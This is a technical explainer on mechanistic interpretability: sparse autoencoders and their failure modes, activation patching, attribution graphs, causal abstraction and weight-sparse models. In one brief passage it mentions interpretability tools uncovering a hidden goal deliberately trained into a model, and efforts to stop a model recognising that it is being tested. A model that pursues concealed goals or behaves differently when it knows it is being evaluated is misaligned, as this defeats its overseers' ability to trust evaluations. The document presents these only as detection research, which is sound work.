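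Descriptions of neurons also leave out the information that attention moves between tokens. Arora and colleagues set neurons to their average activations but left the attention heads running. Their 200 neurons are enough to make the model choose "does" after "The athlete that the managers like". But the list of neurons doesn't show whether the model marks "athlete" as the subject when it first processes the word and carries that information forward, or retrieves the subject from earlier tokens when it predicts the verb.

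## Can a second, trained model extract the features?

If a layer stores its features in superposition, researchers can train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to find the features' overlapping directions. It learns a large dictionary of directions from the first network's activations alone, without a list of concepts to look for. It then represents the layer's activations on each input as a sum of a few directions from that dictionary.

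The method was especially attractive for language models because their residual stream has no privileged directions that are likely to stand for simple concepts, as agarriga explains in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* reported success on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* did the same for a one-layer model. Researchers usually call the dictionary's entries "features", but it is less clear that they are features in the stricter sense of variables that the network uses.

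### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be a list of n activations from one layer. A sparse autoencoder with m dictionary entries, where m is usually much larger than n, computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder, which consists of the weights E and the biases b, turns x into f, a list of m strengths that are never negative. The columns of D are the dictionary entries d₁, …, dₘ. Each is a direction in activation space with length 1, and c is a constant offset. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c. Training adjusts E, b, D and c to minimise the average of this loss over many activations:

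L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that without the first term, the encoder could produce sparse labels unrelated to the activations.

Without the second term, the dictionary could be almost anything. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 1. If the dictionary entries are the neurons themselves, (1, 0) and (0, 1), then strengths of 3 and 1 reconstruct the activations exactly. If the entries are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), strengths of 2.83 and 1.41 do the same, up to rounding. In general, the encoder can multiply x by any invertible matrix M, and the decoder can multiply the result by M⁻¹ to recover x. This works even with a ReLU, because two entries that point in opposite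 directions can carry the positive and negative values. Perfect reconstruction is therefore trivial to achieve. The network's own neurons provide it, as *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* notes.

The penalty breaks the tie between the neurons and the rotated entries. For the activations (3, 1), the penalty is 4λ on the neurons and 4.24λ on the rotated entries. For (2, 2), it is still 4λ on the neurons but only 2.83λ on the rotated entries, because only one of them is nonzero. Over many inputs, training favours directions that can represent each input's activations mostly with a few entries. Researchers hope that these directions are the network's features.

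The penalty uses the sum of the strengths rather than the number of active entries because a count jumps from 0 to 1, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. But penalising the sum also weakens entries that should be strong. If a single entry should have strength 1, minimising (1 − f)² + λf gives f = 1 − λ/2, so its strength is only 0.9 when λ = 0.2. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK keeps the k largest strengths on each input and sets the rest to zero, and JumpReLU gives each entry a threshold below which its strength becomes zero. BatchTopK fixes the number of active entries for a whole batch of inputs, so complicated inputs can use more than simple ones.

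Investigators have to choose both the sparsity and the number of entries in the dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that the dictionary's size is a setting and does not measure how many features the network has. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applied the method to models that control robots. The investigators tried several values of λ and kept the one that left about 50 entries active on average. For a physical robot, no value came close to this at first, because all the activations shared an offset that made up 88–95% of their length. The investigators had to subtract this offset before training.

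### How the penalty can favour the wrong units

Suppose a network represents "red" and "triangle" as two directions at right angles, each with value 0 or 1. A dictionary with one entry for each would describe it correctly. Adding a third entry for "red triangle" makes the penalty smaller:

| Picture | Penalty with "red" and "triangle" | Penalty with "red triangle" added |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1λ | 1λ |
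| Blue triangle | 1λ | 1λ |
| Red triangle | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The new entry lies along the diagonal between the other two directions, and the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 has length 1.41. Both dictionaries can reconstruct all three pictures exactly. If 30% of the pictures are red triangles, the new entry reduces the average penalty by 0.3 × 0.59λ, or about 0.18λ.

A simple encoder can do this. If r and t are the values of "red" and "triangle", the strengths of the three entries are ReLU(r − t), ReLU(t − r) and 1.41 × ReLU(r + t − 1). On a red triangle, they are 0, 0 and 1.41.

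Including the combination can lower the loss even if the dictionary has room for only two entries. Replacing "triangle" with "red triangle" makes the dictionary reconstruct other triangles badly. But with λ = 0.1 and no offset, the swap still lowers the average loss if red triangles are more than about 8.4 times as common as triangles of other colours. Changing only the mix of pictures can therefore change which entries give the lower loss, even though the network stays the same.

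*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger example with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, can describe every combination with two entries active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one per combination, with one active at a time.

Larger dictionaries also tend to replace a broad entry with several narrow ones, a pattern called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues describe an entry for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded text characters. Splitting can be harmless if the broad category is easy to reassemble, but it makes the number of entries a poor guide to the number of features.

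Feature absorption is harder to notice. In the three-entry dictionary, the entry that seems to mean "red" is inactive on red triangles because the "red triangle" entry is active instead. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes an entry for female names that is active on every female name except Lily, which has its own entry. A "dog" entry might be inactive on Pomeranians, and someone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the classifier had not detected a dog. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when one feature is a special case of another, the sparsity penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, provided that the special case sometimes occurs.

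Bushnaq argues that in some networks, no dictionary can match all the variables that the circuits use. For example, a language model could represent a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional space whose dimensions are attributes such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, while others use size alone. The activations equal a sum over the animals, and they also equal a sum over the attributes. A dictionary with both sets at full strength would add up to twice the activations, so a dictionary that reconstructs the activations correctly must get some of the strengths wrong.

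One commenter replied that this is the red-triangle problem again, because the animals are only combinations of attributes and the attributes are the real units. Bushnaq answered that a circuit for facts about elephants would look messy if described only by attributes. The same disagreement arises over whether a network that sorts red and blue eggs and cubes has two features or four. The answer depends on what later parts of the network do with the activations, which a sparse autoencoder's loss doesn't measure.

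### The same network with different dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder's training starts from random weights. If it found the network's true features, a different random start should lead to the same dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired the entries of the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, measuring similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder weights and its dictionary direction were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7.

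The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their entries. For dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the nearest entry in the other dictionary was unrelated.

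The overlap increased with longer training. It was higher for smaller dictionaries than for larger ones, and higher for dictionaries trained with the penalty in the formula above than for TopK dictionaries. Earlier studies found more than 90% overlap between small dictionaries of the original kind trained on GPT-2. But large dictionaries, which researchers build to find more features, overlap the least.

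Theory gives little reason to expect a unique answer. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the problem has a unique solution only under certain conditions, such as very little overlap between dictionary entries, and that nobody knows whether trained dictionaries meet these conditions. The encoder may also be too simple to find the best combination of entries, even with the right dictionary.

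However, the disagreement is less serious than it looks from the percentages. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each entry was to reappear in an independently trained dictionary, across several models, layers and dictionary sizes. The stable entries contributed most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. Removing an unstable entry usually had little effect, and most unstable entries responded to rare surface details of the text.

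Gerasimov and colleagues also found that groups of unstable entries covered the same low-dimensional regions of activation space from one run to the next, but each run divided these regions differently. We would expect this if some features are curves or surfaces. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* found that no single entry captures a whole curved structure, but a group of entries can reconstruct it. In such cases, the investigator should interpret the group as a whole and ignore how its entries divide the structure.

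Leask and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary instead. They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If an added entry reduced the reconstruction error, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it increased the error, it mostly duplicated existing entries. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest.

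They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the dictionary itself, describing its 49,152 entries as combinations of 2,304 more basic parts. An entry for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E. Each entry used four parts on average, and the parts explained about 55% of the variation between entries. A language model given descriptions of an entry's parts picked the correct entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

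This shows that many entries in a large dictionary are not basic units, but it doesn't show that their parts are basic units. The second sparse autoencoder was biased toward short sums, as the first was. The remaining 45% of the variation might also include whatever the Einstein entry represents beyond its parts.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

A dictionary might have interpretable entries because the training text contains interpretable patterns, whatever the network does with them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model describe 100 entries sampled from each dictionary, then measured how well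 the descriptions identified the words that activated each entry.

The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially for the larger models. In a control experiment that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. So the descriptions carried some information, but they could score well without describing anything the network had learned.

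A random network turns the same word into related activations each time, and a dictionary can detect this pattern. In the random networks, most entries responded to one word or a few, such as "trainers" or "small". In the trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words with a common theme. The scores did not measure this difference, so Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained networks.

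They suggest two reasons for the similar scores. Text may already consist of many rare, overlapping concepts, and random layers may preserve this structure. Random layers may also make activations look sparser than their inputs. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field used the idea that natural inputs have sparse structure to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. Chess may be different, because useful concepts such as a knight fork aren't necessarily rare in the data. An earlier study of chess used sparse autoencoders and found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

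Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made the dictionary random instead. In one version, the dictionary entries had to stay within a cosine of 0.8 of their random starting directions. On activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these dictionaries nearly matched normal ones:

| Measure | Restricted dictionary | Normal dictionary |
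|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a concept with one entry | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted editing of facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restriction is looser than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 allows an entry to turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature originally at right angles to it. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have cosines close to 0, so training could still bring these entries much closer to features than chance would. When the entries could not move at all, the share of variation reconstructed fell to 0.58, and the editing score fell to about 0.6. Training the dictionary therefore matters, but the usual scores are poor at showing whether its directions are right. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not a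 rejection of sparse autoencoders.

### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers also test sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from known directions. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. They gave the sparse autoencoders the correct number of entries and the correct sparsity.

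When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they reconstructed about 67% of the variation. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as is probably true in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, though all four reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Almost all the features they found were common ones.

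*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used more realistic artificial data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tended to occur together, and others were special cases of broader ones, as "golden retriever" is of "dog". The dictionaries had only 4,096 entries, on the assumption that real dictionaries always have fewer entries than there are features. The best design scored about 0.88 on a measure of how reliably its entries detected the true features, where 1 is perfect. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers scored 0.974, so the activations contained the information needed to detect the features.

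The design with the best reconstruction had some of the worst entries. It picks entries one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before picking the next, and it used accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap, its reconstruction improved but its entries matched the true features less well. A more powerful encoder is therefore not an obvious fix for the simple encoder's weakness.

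Matryoshka sparse autoencoders produced the best dictionary entries, though their reconstructions were comparatively poor. Their training also requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself. This encourages the early entries to represent broad concepts, so the dictionary is less likely to contain only narrow special cases. *Tree SAE* also proposes learning a hierarchy of entries.

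These tests favour sparse autoencoders in one respect, because every feature is a direction by construction. A dictionary's failure on a real network could be blamed on the network having curved features or no features at all, but a failure in these tests can't be.

### Replacing the activations with the reconstruction

If a dictionary contained everything the network uses, the network should work equally well when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the real activations x. Bushnaq estimates that replacing the activations at a single layer usually leaves a language model no better than one trained with a tenth or a hundredth as much computation. The best result Bushnaq knew of, from a dictionary with 16 million entries for GPT-4, was equivalent to training with about a tenth as much computation. Following features through several layers requires several replacements, which may reduce performance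 further.

Papers often report the damage in a way that makes it look small. Suppose a model's loss is 2, rises to 3 when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and rises to 13 when zeros replace them. The dictionary has then "recovered" (13 − 3)/(13 − 2) = 91% of the loss. Yet a rise from 2 to 3 means the model typically gives the correct token about 63% less probability.

Training computation is only a rough measure of what is missing, because the relation between loss and computation is hard to estimate for most models. The lost performance might come from rare features that the dictionary lacks, or from small errors in the strengths of features it contains. Missing features would be worse for an algorithmic explanation, because a step that depends on one would appear to have no cause.

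### Discoveries, steering and what a dictionary describes

Sparse autoencoders have nevertheless been useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave them a lower priority, but it also calls them a powerful tool for discovering things nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders helped researchers find a hidden goal that others had deliberately trained into a model. They also revealed that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and that models sometimes plan ahead.

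Dictionary entries did less well when the investigators already knew what they wanted. The DeepMind team had expected classifiers built from dictionary entries to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. When Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising that it was being tested, dictionary entries worked no better than ordinary steering directions. The wider dispute about steering is unsettled. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a paper and a reply to it. Judging by their titles, even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders in the paper, while sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines in the reply.

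Successful steering is good evidence that a direction affects the output, but weaker evidence that the direction is one of the network's own units. In the example with coloured shapes, adding the "red triangle" entry to the activations would make the network respond as if the picture were redder and more triangular, even though the network has no variable for red triangles.

A dictionary therefore reflects the network, its data and the penalty, to degrees that vary from entry to entry. The broad themes that appear in later layers of trained networks, but not of random ones, must come partly from what the network learned. Many entries for single words need not, because random networks produce them too. The penalty and the size of the dictionary largely determine whether a colour and a shape share an entry. An interpretable entry that reappears in independent training runs is a reasonable candidate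 for a feature, but not a certain one, since the same data and penalty could produce a "red triangle" entry every time. To settle the matter, an investigator would have to find out whether later parts of the network use colour and shape separately.

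## How are the operations on features identified?

Suppose a later neuron in the dog-breed classifier computes ReLU(2a + 2b − 3), where neurons a and b detect pointed ears and short muzzles. Pointed ears raise this neuron's activation from 0 to 1 if the dog has a short muzzle, but change nothing if it has a long one. The weight from the ear neuron is 2 either way, so we can't tell from that weight alone how pointed ears affect the later neuron. Attention makes this harder in language models, because the same weights can link two words in one sentence and leave them unconnected in another.

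Researchers usually look for operations one behaviour at a time, by trying to isolate a circuit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe circuits as features linked by weights, and define a circuit as the smallest part of a network's graph responsible for a given task. Investigators can look for circuits by observation, inspecting weights and activations without changing them, or by intervention, changing something inside the network and recording the effect.

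### Reading the weights between neurons

If the neurons at both ends of a weight are interpretable, the weight can be too. For example, one of InceptionV1's car detectors has positive weights from a window detector at the top of the area it covers and from a wheel detector at the bottom, so it responds to windows above wheels. *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that started this line of work, proposed that individual weights deserve serious investigation, even if tracing them takes thousands of hours.

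The most thorough attempt to identify these operations concerned InceptionV1's curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves facing a particular way. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traced how the network builds them. According to *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026), the researchers sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families, then followed the weights back from the curve detectors to the pixels. The earliest neurons detect edges and stripes at particular angles. Later ones combine these into rough lines, then clean lines and early curves, and finally curves.

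They then tested this account by setting the weights of a blank network by hand, following the algorithm they had inferred and without copying the trained weights. On synthetic curves of many sizes and angles, the handmade neurons responded much as the trained ones did. This is unusually good evidence, because a mistake about an important step would probably have produced neurons that didn't detect curves. But the handmade version handled colours and textures poorly, so it left out part of what the trained network does.

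Weights are harder to read when features overlap. In the earlier example of three features stored in two neurons, the readout for feature 1 has a weight of −0.5 from feature 2 only because their directions overlap, and that weight does nothing useful. A large model has an enormous number of these interference weights, and they are hard to tell from the useful ones by reading a list of weights.

### Ablation and patching

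Investigators can test which parts of a network matter to its output. In ablation, they replace an activation with a fixed value and see what happens to the output. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, let that run finish, and check whether its output moves towards that of the run they copied from.

The choice of replacement value matters. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 for pointed ears and 5 for floppy ears, and a later neuron computes ReLU(6 − n), where n is the first neuron's activation. The later neuron then outputs 0 for pointed ears and 1 for floppy ones. If we set n to zero, the later neuron outputs 6, which no dog could produce. If we set n to its average of 5.5, the later neuron outputs 0.5, as if the ears were halfway between. If we patch in the 5 from a floppy-eared dog, it outputs 1, which tests the distinction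 between pointed and floppy ears. Arora and colleagues used average values in their main tests partly because zeros can put a network into states it never normally reaches.

Patching can also reveal how features combine, if investigators do it in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* (2024). Suppose a later neuron needs either both pointed ears and a short muzzle, or just one of them:

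| Rule | Remove "pointed ears" from a dog with both features | Add "pointed ears" to a dog with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Both features needed | The later neuron switches off | No effect |
| Either feature enough | No effect | The later neuron switches on |

An investigator who only removed features would conclude, under the second rule, that ears don't matter.

Real networks contain many such redundancies. Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied a well-known one in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They gave GPT-2 Small sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model usually completes with "Mary". They used a form of patching to find a circuit of 26 attention heads behind this behavior. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.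 When they ablated the name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before started copying the name.

This backup behaviour is the typical reason ablation fails. A part can perform most of a computation in an ordinary run and still appear unimportant when removed. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation between whole layers in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training. Dropout therefore can't be the only cause of backups. Investigators can look for backups by removing parts in groups, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of parts.

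### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Ablation and patching test parts the investigator has already chosen. If the features are in superposition, the network's neurons may be the wrong parts to test. A sparse autoencoder provides other candidates, but it only describes the activations at one point in terms of features, not how the network computes one set of features from another. A transcoder is a similar model that learns to imitate a step of the computation. It predicts a feed-forward network's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary.

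In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained transcoders whose features can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of their own layer and all later ones. They used up to 10 million features for an 18-layer language model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then built a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for every feed-forward network. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong and easy prompts, which it predicted with at least 80% confidence.

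To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues made the replacement model match the original more closely. They froze the attention patterns at their values from the original run and added error terms equal to the difference between the transcoder's outputs and the real ones. Each feature's total input, before its threshold, is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An earlier feature's contribution is its activation times a weight. For example, a feature for "say D" might receive 1.2 from "Digital", 0.5 from "inside an acronym" and 0.3 from an error term, for a total of 2. The attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so they prune it, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth.

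In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completed the acronym in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for saying each word's first letter, to a feature for saying "DAG". The word "National" hardly matters in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. The method can't explain this because it freezes the attention patterns, so the graph includes the information that attention moved but not why it was moved.

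Error terms leave a different kind of gap because they have no incoming arrows, so 15% of the total in the "say D" example is unexplained. They also make the corrected replacement's output match the original's exactly on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and checked whether later features and the output responded as the graph predicted. They mostly did. The companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the investigators tried. According to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from several other organisations have since replicated and extended the method.

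A cross-layer transcoder may also leave out steps of the algorithm. Suppose a network computes B from A and then C from B. Because a cross-layer feature can write to many layers, a single feature for A could supply both B and C directly. The outputs would be right, but the graph would have an arrow straight from A to C, whereas the network computes C from B. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known, where the transcoder replaces deep chains of steps with sums of shallow ones. It is unclear how often this happens in language models, though it can't always happen, since some published graphs contain intermediate steps.

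### Testing a proposed algorithm by swapping its variables

In causal abstraction, the investigator instead starts with a complete algorithm, such as the one for the matching task in the first section, and tests whether the network follows it. The test needs an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the values of the algorithm's variables. For the handmade matching network, the variables B1 and B2 record whether the inputs match within the first and second pairs, respectively. The map computes B1 from the first two neurons and B2 from the other two.

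An interchange intervention takes two inputs, a base and a source, and swaps the source's value of one variable into the run on the base. The investigator does this in the algorithm and in the network, then compares the answers. Here is one swap of B1:

| Run | Input | First-layer activations | B1 | B2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Source | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
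| Base with B1 from the source | – | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

In the algorithm, B1 and B2 are now equal, so the answer changes to "yes". In the network, the first two activations come from the source and the other two from the base. All four are 0, as they would be for two matching pairs, so the network also answers "yes". Neither input gives "yes" by itself, so the network can't have got this right by repeating one of its original answers.

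Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source, and this map is right on all of them. If an investigator wrongly places B1 in the first neuron alone, swapping that neuron gives the right answer in 160 cases and the wrong one in 80. In the other 16, the first two neurons are both active, which no input can cause, and the answer depends on how the next layer responds. The accuracy is therefore between 62.5% and 69%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, even though the investigator has found only half of the variable.

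In trained networks, the variables may lie along directions that mix many neurons. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to look for these directions, adjusting the map until the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied a version of it to the language model Alpaca, which had to say whether an amount of money fell between two others. The algorithm that matched best had two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the amount was above the lower limit and one for whether it was below the upper limit.

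The method can only test algorithms that somebody has thought of. It also needs a limit on how complicated the map can be, since Sutter and colleagues proved that sufficiently complicated maps can match almost any network to any algorithm.

### The interpretability-illusion dispute

Even a simple map can mislead if researchers choose it for its effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), using a network with one input x and three hidden neurons. The hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it always equals x. Only the third neuron passes x to the output, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always 0.

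We can also swap the value along the direction that mixes the first two neurons equally, from a source with x = 3 into a base with x = 1. The average of the two neurons is 0.5 in the base and 1.5 in the source, so the swap adds 1 to each. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. This is the result we'd expect if the direction stored x, and the same holds for any other pair of values. But the swap works by using the first neuron, which doesn't affect the output, to set the second neuron, which is normally inactive.

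Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. They also found examples in language models, in the Mary and John task and in the recall of facts. In the Mary and John task, they used the earlier circuit analysis to guide where they looked, and also found a direction that they considered genuine. They did not conclude that investigators should stop patching directions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al.* that reasonable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples in language models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

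A simple example supports the first of these arguments. Let a be 1 if a dog's left ear is up and b be 1 if its right ear is up. Suppose two neurons compute a + b and a − b, and the output reads only the first, so it counts raised ears. If every test photograph shows exactly one raised ear, the first neuron looks inactive in the sense that it is always 1, while the second varies but has no effect on the output. Yet the average of the two neurons equals a. Swapping in a raised left ear for a dog with only its right ear up changes the activations from (1, −1) to (2, 0) and the output from 1 to 2, which is correct for a dog with both ears up.

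We could tell this network from the three-neuron one by trying more inputs. A photograph of a dog with two raised ears would produce the activations (2, 0) without any intervention, whereas no value of x activates the second neuron in Makelov and colleagues' example. So a successful swap is better evidence when ordinary inputs also produce the state it creates. This is harder to check in a large model, because an investigator who never sees a pathway in use may not have found the right inputs.

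### Networks trained with few connections

Another way to deal with tangled operations is to train a network with fewer of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had only a few connections.

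The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning procedure searched for the smallest set of model parts, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

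The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. An early layer has one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark, and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value determines which mark comes next.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, even without pruning, and so did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction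 about unfamiliar inputs is stronger evidence for this explanation than the circuit's small size.

These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models with the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they do not expect the approach to reach the level of leading models. They have tried linking a sparse model to a dense one with trained translations between their activations. Changing the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model then made the dense model much more likely to use the other mark. A similar change in another task had a weaker effect.

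Small circuits can also misrepresent how a model works. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post from February 2026, describes a replication with models trained on simple stories, in which sparse models again had smaller circuits in most cases. But the author also pruned a model on a nonsense task, in which it had to produce "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had about ten parts.

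The post's most telling test used prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should complete with "him". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people were always opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's pronoun. When both people had the same sex, the original model still gave the right answer 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the second method. Many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong on these same-sex prompts. Different random starts of the same pruning procedure gave circuits that behaved completely differently.

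These experiments set the removed parts to zero. This gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages did, but the author later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. The criticism may therefore apply less to Gao and colleagues' circuits, and it applies least to the bracket circuit, which predicted errors in the complete model. A commenter suggested a more general cause. Suppose one part raises a score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a search for small circuits can discard two parts that each matter. A large network has many such combinations.

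Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero at a time, recorded where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to predict those places. A program passed if restoring the weight only where the program indicated repaired at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%. On text the language model hadn't seen, about 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models had programs that passed reliably. The share was 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% in a dense model of the same design and 0.4% in the dense model Pythia-70M. Training with few connections therefore helps, but most of the nonzero weights still had no short program that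 passed. The programs also describe only where a weight matters, not what it does there.

### Splitting the weights

In a dense network, single weights may be the wrong units for the same reason that single neurons may be. Parameter decomposition instead splits each weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices. For example,

W = [3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1],

where a semicolon separates the rows. On the input (1, 1), the second part outputs (0, 0) and the first outputs (4, 4), the same as W. On the input (1, −1), the first part outputs (0, 0) and the second outputs (2, −2), again the same as W. All four weights are in use on both inputs, but only one of the two parts is. Each part reads a single direction from the input and writes a single direction to the output, so it is already a simple operation.

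Two versions of the method published in 2025 recovered known mechanisms in toy models, but their developers had not applied them to a complete language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained a decomposition of 24 of its matrices, all except those that translate tokens into vectors and back. A second network estimates which parts of the decomposition are needed for each token. Training favours decompositions in which few parts are needed at a time and the rest can be removed without changing the output.

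The unneeded parts must be removable in any combination, whether fully or partly. Otherwise, one could invent a separate part for every piece of training text, design it to give the right output there, and call all the others unnecessary. These parts would fit the data perfectly without explaining how the network works. The stricter condition also detects pairs of parts that cancel each other out, because removing only one of them would change the output. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method tests random ones and also searches for those that change the output most.

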